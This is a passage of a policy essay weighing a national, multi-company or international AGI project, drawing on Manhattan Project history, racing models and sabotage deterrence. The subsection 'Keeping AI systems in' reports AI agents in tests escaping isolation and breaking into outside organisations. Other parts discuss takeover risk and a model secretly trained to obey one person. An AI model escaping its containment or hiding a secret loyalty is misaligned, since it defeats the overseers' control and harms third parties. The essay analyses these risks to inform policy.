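### Electricity, permits and priority orders

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They thought the government could secure this power without much difficulty. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could direct enough of it to one site. It could also expand a large data-centre project already under way, such as the one at Abilene, Texas.

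The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. An eight-chip H100 server uses 10,200 watts, so 27 million of the chips would need 34 gigawatts, or 38 with cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do the same work with less power, but at the 40 percent yearly efficiency gain that Berg and Ho assumed, it would take nearly five years to cut 38 gigawatts to 7.4, and the project buys chips for only three. They also seem to have multiplied the power by 0.4 because the chips would run at 40 percent of their top speed. But a chip spends much of the remaining time moving data and waiting for it, which also takes power. The project might need well over 10 gigawatts, more than the 8.8 gigawatts of planned gas plants could supply.

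Private companies also have difficulty getting enough power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. According to the study, industry will probably be able to supply the chips and the money, but the power is less certain. The leading system in March 2025, the first Colossus, used about 300 megawatts.

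According to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity, but only by planning three to five years ahead. A government could shorten that wait by speeding up permits and by using the Defense Production Act to put its orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other buyers' orders.

It could also do this for private data centres. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order to speed up federal permits for them. The priority orders that the Commission wanted to use in 2024 could also serve private data centres, although they don't increase the supply of turbines. Of the powers that could speed up AI development, pooling rival companies' chips comes closest to requiring a national project.

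### Researchers and secrecy

Berg and Ho warned that some of the work has to happen in sequence, because developers run smaller experiments before they risk an enormous training run. If five experiments take two months each and each depends on the previous result, they take ten months, however many chips are available. They thought this might partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. They did not estimate how many researchers a project would need.

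A merged project would let researchers from rival companies stop repeating one another's experiments. But some would refuse to work for the government, and others would fail to get a security clearance. If sharing results made everyone 30 percent more productive but a quarter of the researchers did not join, the project would get slightly less done than the separate companies had (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975). Nobody knows the real numbers, so a government can't assume that merging the teams would speed up their work.

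A national project would have a clearer advantage in secrecy. A state can vet employees, use its intelligence agencies to look for spies, and prosecute people who leak. Berg and Ho left open how secret their project would be, but a data centre that uses more electricity than New York would be almost impossible to hide. Outsiders can already learn a good deal about foreign data centres. Ben Cottier of Epoch, for example, estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A national project could therefore protect a model's weights and the methods used to make it, but it probably couldn't hide that it was training something very large. The government could also help private companies protect their weights, though it would have less control over who worked there.

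### Does anyone know how to build AGI?

All of this assumes that more computing would lead to AGI. Kristinn Thórisson, who has worked on AI for over forty years, thinks it would not. In *Laughable Madness*, his response to the Commission's recommendation, he argued that money can't force a discovery. The Manhattan Project began with a tested theory of nuclear energy, from one of the most developed fields of science. In his view, AI has no comparable theory of intelligence, only partial ones that make few testable predictions.

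Thórisson compared a Manhattan Project for AGI to one for alchemy in the 1100s. Alchemists had impressive tools but no theory of matter, so they could not have known that their methods would never make gold, and ten times the money would not have brought them closer. He also thought that training a model on human writing could not recover the mental processes that produced it. He expected a crash programme to deliver more of the same unreliable technology, and he thought its makers would then redefine "AGI" so they could claim success.

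Some of his claims are testable. He wrote that neural networks generalise poorly, if at all, beyond their training data, and his example was GPT-4, then more than a year old, failing at tic-tac-toe. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. He also wrote that these systems go straight from input to output, but many newer models work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

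The evidence from 2026 also fits poorly with Thórisson's view. Aschenbrenner's forecasts relied heavily on the idea that more computing would keep producing better models, and most of the technical forecasts that Dubach checked were holding up in May 2026. Thórisson had called generative AI a solution in search of a problem, yet by October Microsoft could not keep up with demand. Strong sales don't show that a product is intelligent, but they do make "disappointing" a poor description of the technology.

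Steam engines are another precedent, besides alchemy, for trying to build something without a theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot developed a theory of how efficient such engines could be. In between, engineers improved the engines by trial and error. Recent AI looks more like steam engines than alchemy, because its results have kept improving, while the alchemists' never did.

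Thórisson can reasonably reply that improving the steam engine never produced an aeroplane. Steady improvement does not show that the present method leads to AGI, and scaling laws don't settle the question either. If the exponent b in the scaling law is 0.05, using 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 removes about 37 percent of the error that computing can remove (1 − 10,000^(−0.05)). Pooling the companies' chips, which multiplies computing by four or five, removes about 7 percent. Nobody can say whether either reduction would be enough to reach AGI.

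AGI therefore only partly meets the "known science" condition. Its developers have a method that works and keeps improving, which is much more than a Nanhattan Project would have had in 2001, but they still have no equivalent of Frisch and Peierls's estimate.

If Thórisson is right that something important is missing, public money may be useful. He wants more basic research on how intelligence works, and companies have less reason to pay for a theory that their competitors could read and use. Even $1 billion a year would be less than 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project's peak share would cost today. A government could fund this research without pooling anyone's chips, and the research would be useful whether or not the companies' present method turns out to be enough.

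## One national project, several companies or an international body

AI companies already have money and chips, so the case for a national AGI project depends largely on whether a government would develop AGI more safely than they would. A government could merge the leading companies' efforts into one project or let them compete under its rules. Several countries could also build AGI together. People who compare these options disagree mostly about how well each would protect models from theft, how much it would tempt developers to cut corners on safety, how much power it would give a few people, and who could hold those people to account.

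*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single project with several. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very powerful AI. The paper defines a centralised project as one that does all the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Companies under strict regulation still count as several projects if more than one of them can do pre-training.

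### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would probably protect it as it protects its own secrets. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect it to be harder to steal from. But foreign spies would try harder and start earlier, because one project would hold everything worth stealing.

The Manhattan Project leaked despite its secret site, wartime powers and military guards. Security officers kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Soviet intelligence first heard that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project. In April 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin because British and American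 scientists had suddenly stopped publishing much about fission, which suggested that their work had become secret.

Four known spies worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, helped develop the implosion bomb and gave Soviet intelligence details of its design. Theodore Hall, another physicist, David Greenglass, an Army machinist, and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, also passed on secrets. Seborer's spying became public only in 2019 (Gibson 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee 2021) concludes that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful, because Seborer saw only a small part of the project. Most of the Soviet Union's atomic spies volunteered out of sympathy for communism, so a security officer looking for debts or bribes would probably have missed them.

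OSTI estimates that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the first American test, so without the spies the American monopoly might have lasted 61 to 67 months. A leak from an AGI project could be worse, because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a thief with an AI model's weights only needs enough chips to run it.

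Merging companies would not by itself reduce the danger from insiders. Suppose one in 5,000 employees is a spy. A company where 1,000 people can access the weights has an 18 percent chance of employing at least one spy, and for five such companies together, the chance is 63 percent. A merged project with all 5,000 people would have the same chance, and its spy might be able to access everyone's work. Better vetting that reduced the rate to one in 50,000 would lower the chance to just under 10 percent, but the government could also vet the employees of five separate companies.

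The companies do seem to need help with security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed over 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, and one researcher told them of a running joke that his American company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. They also described a $20,000 attack that could disable a data centre costing billions for six months. Most of their sources are anonymous and the published copy has many redactions, so outsiders can't check much of this. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought it entirely possible in late 2026 that the Chinese government was stealing American model weights. He suggested that Congress could make companies fix their security before training more powerful models.

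That would be cheaper than a merger and easier to reverse. It might not be enough, since teams studying the problem had told the Harrises that an existing data centre probably can't be made secure against a foreign state. But the companies could still own any new data centres, so the evidence supports government involvement in security more strongly than it supports a single project.

#### Keeping AI systems in

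Developers also have to stop their own AI systems from escaping, and in 2026 companies failed at this several times. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, and that were supposed to be isolated, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a group that tests AI systems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) linked such attacks to fears that AI might escape human control.

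These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot yet reliably contain their most capable systems, but weaker evidence that a government could, because a national project would hire many of the same people and use much of the same software. It could keep all its computers off the internet, unlike a company that serves millions of customers online. But OpenAI had also believed its agents were isolated.

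The public learned of the July attack because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If agents from a secret national project broke into a company, the company might never find out whose they were, and officials would have a reason not to tell it.

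### Pressure to cut corners

A single project would remove the competition that tempts companies to rush safety work. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow a race between companies.

Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, and they may publish safety research to appear more responsible. Customers may pay for a safer product, but only if they can tell which one is safer. They will notice a model that gives rude answers but not one that would deceive its owner only in rare circumstances.

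The best safety argument for a single project comes from Aschenbrenner's point about using a lead to make time for safety work. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, and its three leading companies are within two months of each other. One of them gets a worrying test result and wants three months to investigate. If it stops, both domestic rivals may overtake it. A single project could take the three months and still be six months ahead of China.

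A regulator could make all three companies stop for the same three months. Aschenbrenner doubted that regulation would work fast enough. In *Situational Awareness* he imagined a year of drastic weekly changes, in which officials would have to make such decisions from ambiguous measurements, perhaps while receiving intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He was not confident that a government project would cope either, but he thought start-ups would do worse.

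Companies sometimes pause training without being ordered to. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But the attack was public and embarrassing, and two weeks is much less than three months. A company might not pause if only its own staff knew of the problem and a rival was close behind.

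A president who had persuaded Congress to fund a national project in order to beat China would find it awkward to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead. The project's benefit to safety therefore depends on how the government had justified it as well as on the number of competitors.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would concentrate power because it would have more chips and researchers than any one company, and no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Companies that compete for customers usually offer better products sooner and at lower prices, whereas a monopoly could keep its strongest models for itself and the government.

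A single project would probably also be closer to the government, because a president has time to deal personally with one AI project but not with ten. If the president and the project's director worked together, neither would be much of a check on the other.

Some critics of a single national project fear a coup most. Someone inside the project might give a model a secret loyalty, training it to appear to serve everyone while obeying one person. Experts at other companies might notice something odd if they could buy and test the model, but this would be much harder if it never left a secure building.

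A government could write rules to limit these dangers, such as requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a monopoly would follow such rules only as a matter of policy, while a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. They had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules.

Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but by the head of a company. He points out that democracies keep their governments' nuclear weapons in check through a chain of command, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by letting several companies own arsenals, and that these safeguards have worked for a long time. He writes that the special boards of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in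 November 2023 and took him back within days.

This is a serious argument, but the old safeguards work because leaders need other people. A president who wanted to seize power would need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them might refuse, but a superintelligence could do much of their work. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

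Having several companies doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. If this happens fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens to the rest of the world, and would share power only if it chose to. The essay *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about concentrated power, concedes that many separate developers may struggle to agree on high safety standards.

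Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading company sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Effective computing counts improvements in method as well as extra chips. If it grew fourfold a year, the rivals would be about twenty months behind, and faster growth would shorten the gap. That is close enough to limit an ordinary commercial lead, but perhaps not a lead gained through an intelligence explosion. Selling the weights would also give spies more places to steal them from.

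Hadshar and Davidson expect rising costs to reduce the number of AI projects, but not necessarily to one. If training a leading model costs $200 billion and the market is worth $500 billion, two companies that split the market equally would each take in $250 billion and make a $50 billion profit. If a third company joined them, each would take in about $167 billion and lose money.

### Accountability

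A national project would answer to elected officials, but they would need to know what it was doing. Congressional leaders lacked that knowledge during the Manhattan Project. Officials who oversee private AI companies today also have trouble getting information. The Harrises heard from dozens of people that companies filter what they tell the government through their policy staff, and that some researchers who want to share concerns with officials may not do so. They recommended that a national project's overseers speak directly to researchers, and that researchers have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they do.

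They also looked to the rules for nuclear weapons, under which several people may have to approve an order and prove their identity with secret codes. These rules would be hard to copy because a missile crew can decide little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while the operator of a general AI system can ask it for almost anything. Someone would have to decide which requests need more than one person's approval.

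Companies answer to shareholders, customers and the courts, but none of them has the job of preventing a catastrophe. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary audits. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because their behavior is harder to understand.

Congress could make audits compulsory, though probably not against the president's wishes. According to Wiblin, the Democrats will have 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of 435 House seats from January 2027. They would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most laws need in practice. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong AI law is unlikely to get enough votes to override a veto at the present level of concern, but narrower measures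 such as whistleblower protections might.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against one project

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should feel confident that centralising is good, and their best guess is that it is "probably net bad". They think it would concentrate power to an extreme degree and do little to reduce the chance of an AI takeover, because China would speed up its own work in response. They also expect the government could regulate several companies well enough and protect them from spies.

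They admit they could be wrong about each point. Regulation might fail, only a single project might be secure enough, or China might have too few chips to respond. The 2026 incidents make their confidence in regulated companies look somewhat optimistic, though the companies were not strictly regulated at the time.

The conclusion also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that does not share human goals below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Suppose that a single project would reduce the risk of a takeover by a fifth but double the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 3 to 6 percent, and that the two outcomes are equally bad:

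| Risk of AI takeover with several companies | Total risk with several companies | Total risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 14% |
| 40% | 43% | 38% |

One project is slightly worse in the first case and clearly better in the second. Someone who accepted Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning about power but was much more worried about a takeover could therefore support centralising. That person would first have to believe that one project would reduce the risk by a fifth, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt.

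They think the design of an arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One option is a single project that only pre-trains models and tests their safety, and must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. This would end the race to pre-train while keeping competition for customers. But the project would still hold the best models, and someone would have to make sure it did nothing else with them. Alternatively, several companies could pre-train their own models but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one.

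### Soft nationalisation

A government can also take control of companies gradually without buying them, a process called "soft nationalisation". Officials might begin with contracts and security standards, then require licences for new models, and later put their own people on company boards. There is no obvious point at which regulation becomes nationalisation, and the government may never need to own the companies if the milder measures achieve its aims.

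The United States already does some of this in other industries. Foreign-owned companies that do secret defence work often have to accept American directors approved by the Pentagon. In 2025 the government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions without owning the company. A golden share in an AI company might let officials stop it from selling its model weights or moving its data centres abroad.

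By mid-2026 the government had gained a good deal of influence over AI companies in similar ways. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic got government approval before widely releasing their latest models, after a process that involved licensing requirements, threats of export controls, and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had clashed with Anthropic over the military use of AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the dispute brought the question of state control to wider public attention. But Dubach notes that by May the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a national AGI project.

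Soft nationalisation could deal with some of the problems of private development. Security rules could apply to every company, and a licensing body could make all of them wait for the same safety test. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom the Harrises interviewed, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running an AGI project day to day. *America's Superintelligence Project* therefore recommends a partnership in which private investors keep funding improvements in AI and receive some of the profits, while the government pays for security, control and oversight.

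Officials could gain power without clear responsibility. If the government informally approves a model that proves harmful after a company releases it, each can blame the other. Courts and voters also have more difficulty examining threats than a published rule. Trump's Super Intelligence Force does not yet solve this, because his announcement did not specify its oversight powers, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026). Jay Clayton, one of the force's four leaders, expected the details to emerge through discussion and pointed to the risk models that the financial industry developed with its regulators.

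Some critics want much more state control, and others want much less. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. His premise is nearly the same as Aschenbrenner's, but he worries mainly about billionaires, while Aschenbrenner worries mainly about China. Adam Thierer, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), replies that every major technological revolution has produced calls for far-reaching political control. He is right that many such calls were mistaken, but that history is a poor guide to a technology that its makers describe as potentially catastrophic.

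### Why the Baruch Plan failed

An international body could in principle prevent any one country from controlling AGI. Phoenix and Treder proposed a central authority to administer nanofactories for a similar reason. The closest historical attempt was the 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought that inspection alone would fail, because a country could claim that a plant was for peaceful purposes and inspectors would have to guess the country's intentions. If only the authority were allowed to own such plants, inspectors would just have to find one that belonged to someone else.

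Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, with no member of the Security Council able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before setting up a system of control.

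The two governments could not agree on who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. The Soviet Union was secretly building one, with information from Fuchs, and inspectors would have discovered the project.

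Voting was another obstacle, because the United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations and Soviet leaders expected to lose any vote on punishment if they gave up the veto. The United States also did little to build trust, and exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

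### Proposals for an international AGI project

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for an international project. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, partly to share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a similar laboratory for AI in 2017. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Publishing results suits physics and might suit AI safety research, but publishing an AGI's weights would give everyone access to them. An international AGI project might also have to stop others from building AGI, and CERN offers no precedent for that because it never had to restrict physics research elsewhere.

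*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else but allow AI systems for narrow purposes. The proposal follows the logic of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, since any large training run outside the consortium would break the rules whatever its purpose. The paper sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban, and the Baruch Plan failed for lack of such agreement.

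Some scholars think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that it is misdirecting AI policy. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a commercial precedent instead, because people will probably use AGI mostly for business. Intelsat was an international organisation that countries set up in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment shares, and the United States began with 61 percent.

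William MacAskill developed the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training elsewhere. They would divide control of the chips and model weights so that no single member had all of them. The monopoly would let the project slow down for safety without losing to a competitor, as long as other countries obeyed the ban.

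#### Verification and secrecy

That condition is the hardest part. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its power supply, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Chips that record their own work and let others shut them down remotely would help, but in 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project* called them years away. No national security professional the Harrises had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. Most of these professionals had jobs that required them to distrust those countries, but they could cite real violations, such as Russia's breach of a treaty on medium-range missiles.

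Secrets could also leak from more governments in an international project. A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought that preventing the technology from spreading would be "hard, if not impossible", and that this alone might make the project a bad idea. The history of the Manhattan Project partly supports him. Klaus Fuchs, one of the four known spies at Los Alamos, came with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain to vet him. But the other three were Americans, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the secret.

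#### Speed

CERN's founders spent about five years getting from an early proposal to a working organisation, and its first accelerator started in 1957. An AGI project that took this long to set up might begin after companies had already built AGI. Intelsat moved faster because its members started with an interim agreement. They signed it in August 1964 and launched their first satellite the following April, but their permanent agreement did not take effect until 1973. MacAskill likewise wants to avoid fixing major decisions permanently at the start. But whoever controls an AGI under the interim rules may be able to write the permanent ones.

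#### Votes

Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. If a simple majority were enough, it could win every vote alone, and the other members would mostly be investors who could object but not outvote it. If important decisions needed two thirds, the United States would have to win over nearly a third of the other members' votes. The other members could then block a reckless American decision, but they could not overrule the United States if it refused to stop.

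A smaller American share of the votes would protect the other members better but give the United States less reason to join, since its companies already lead the field. Sharing the cost is an incentive, but a weaker one while private investors are willing to pay. The members could also agree to keep the model weights and chips in several countries. This might protect them more than votes would, provided that the largest member could not seize or replace what was held elsewhere.

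Aschenbrenner suggested a closer alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the bomb and not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. What happened next shows that junior partners in such an alliance risk being shut out. In August 1946 Truman signed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, which then had to develop its own bomb. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they voted on the law.

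## Whether a national project wins a race or starts one

Supporters of a national AGI project usually warn that without one, China will build AGI before the United States does. The Manhattan Project began with a similar fear about Germany, but the Germans had barely tried to build a bomb.

### The German bomb programme

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In 1940 it captured a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor.

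Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and passed the research to a civilian council. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Heisenberg and decided to keep the work small. Roosevelt approved the $90 million plan that same month.

The Allies did not know this. In late 1943 the United States set up the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the armies through Europe looking for German research. In November 1944 they found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans did not have a working reactor. The following April they found the most advanced German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, and it had never sustained a chain reaction.

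By then the United States had another possible use for the bomb, because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use it against Japan. The plants were also nearly finished, and officials who had spent close to $2 billion would have had to explain to Congress why they were stopping.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he thought only the threat of an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. Near the end of 1944, James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat left before the year was out. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because it might save American lives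 in the war with Japan, and some because leaving could hurt their careers. He also remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, though he published this account four decades later.

The Manhattan Project therefore won a race against Germany, which had mostly dropped out, and helped start another against the Soviet Union. Stalin had known about the American work for years through spies such as Klaus Fuchs, but had kept his own programme fairly small. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put Lavrentiy Beria, head of the NKVD (the Soviet interior ministry), in charge of a much larger effort. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American bomb made the work urgent, and Fuchs supplied a design that Soviet scientists could use.

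Officials in 1941 could not have known how little progress Germany would make toward a bomb, so starting the project was sensible. Continuing it is harder to defend as a response to Germany, because nobody had set a date or a test to decide whether the original reason still held. A government that started an AGI project out of fear of China could write such a test into the law that funds it.

### A model of two racing teams

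A race can be dangerous even when the rival is real. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of why. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

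A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can finish first only by choosing a level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

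s − D > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > D/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of D/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it is any more careful, the other team has a reason to take fewer precautions and pass it.

If D is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader can maintain 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while keeping e at 1 also lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a project with a large lead could use some of it for safety, as long as the project doesn't raise enmity by as much as it raises the lead.

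Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when nobody can choose how far ahead to be. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, which I set to 1 here. A higher maximum would make skill matter more, compared with cutting corners, and lower the risk. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
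|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, two teams are safer than five at the same level of enmity. But when every team knows all the capabilities, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face almost exactly the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. If the United States and China each merged their companies into a national project, and this made each country twice as hostile to the other's success, the mergers would not reduce the risk in the model. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of merging, because a merged team would have more capability than one drawn at random, and if only one country merged its companies, its lead might grow.

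The table also shows that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how many precautions to drop to catch up. This is a problem for governments, which need information about a rival to find out whether there is a race.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that it leaves out uncertain information, varying levels of enmity between teams, and changes during the race. The teams in the model also cannot steal each other's work, attack each other or agree to stop, although the paper suggests agreements as a way out. The model assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, which may not be true of superintelligence.

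### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that is losing a race could also attack the leader's computers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to do this. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state would have two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of it and dominate everyone else. Either way, the state would want to stop the project before it succeeded. It could secretly sabotage a training run, hack the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. The paper calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

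On this view, a crash programme to build superintelligence would invite an attack before it could give its owner any advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want governments to keep it stable by stating which actions would lead to which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. They still want the United States to compete with China in making chips and using AI in its armed forces.

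Their historical examples are less reassuring. After the Second World War, Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, and both countries built bombs. Leaders do consider preventive attacks, as Gubrud feared they would with nanotechnology, but may decide the risk of war is too great.

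Sabotage short of war has a longer record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water equipment at a plant Germany was using, but the plant was working again within months, and the Allies attacked it twice more. Germany had already decided against a large programme, so it is unclear how much the sabotage mattered. A computer worm later destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite the cyberattacks. In these cases sabotage at most delayed the programmes, though a delay of a few months might matter more in AI than it did in nuclear physics.

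*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that sabotage can be a stable deterrent only if each side can see and disrupt the other's project. The ability to disrupt may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles will be the only threat left, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. Governments are supposed to want that security for their own AI companies because it would also stop spies from stealing model weights. But better protection leaves a frightened rival with fewer options between doing nothing and starting a war.

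The threat also needs a trigger that both sides recognise. Companies train larger models every year to sell to customers, and nothing marks a particular training run as a bid for superintelligence. A state might attack too early, over an ordinary commercial model, or too late. The victim may also be unable to tell whether a training run failed because of sabotage or a mistake by the company's own engineers.

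*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A country losing the race could set everyone back by disrupting the island's chip factories.

### The Manhattan Trap

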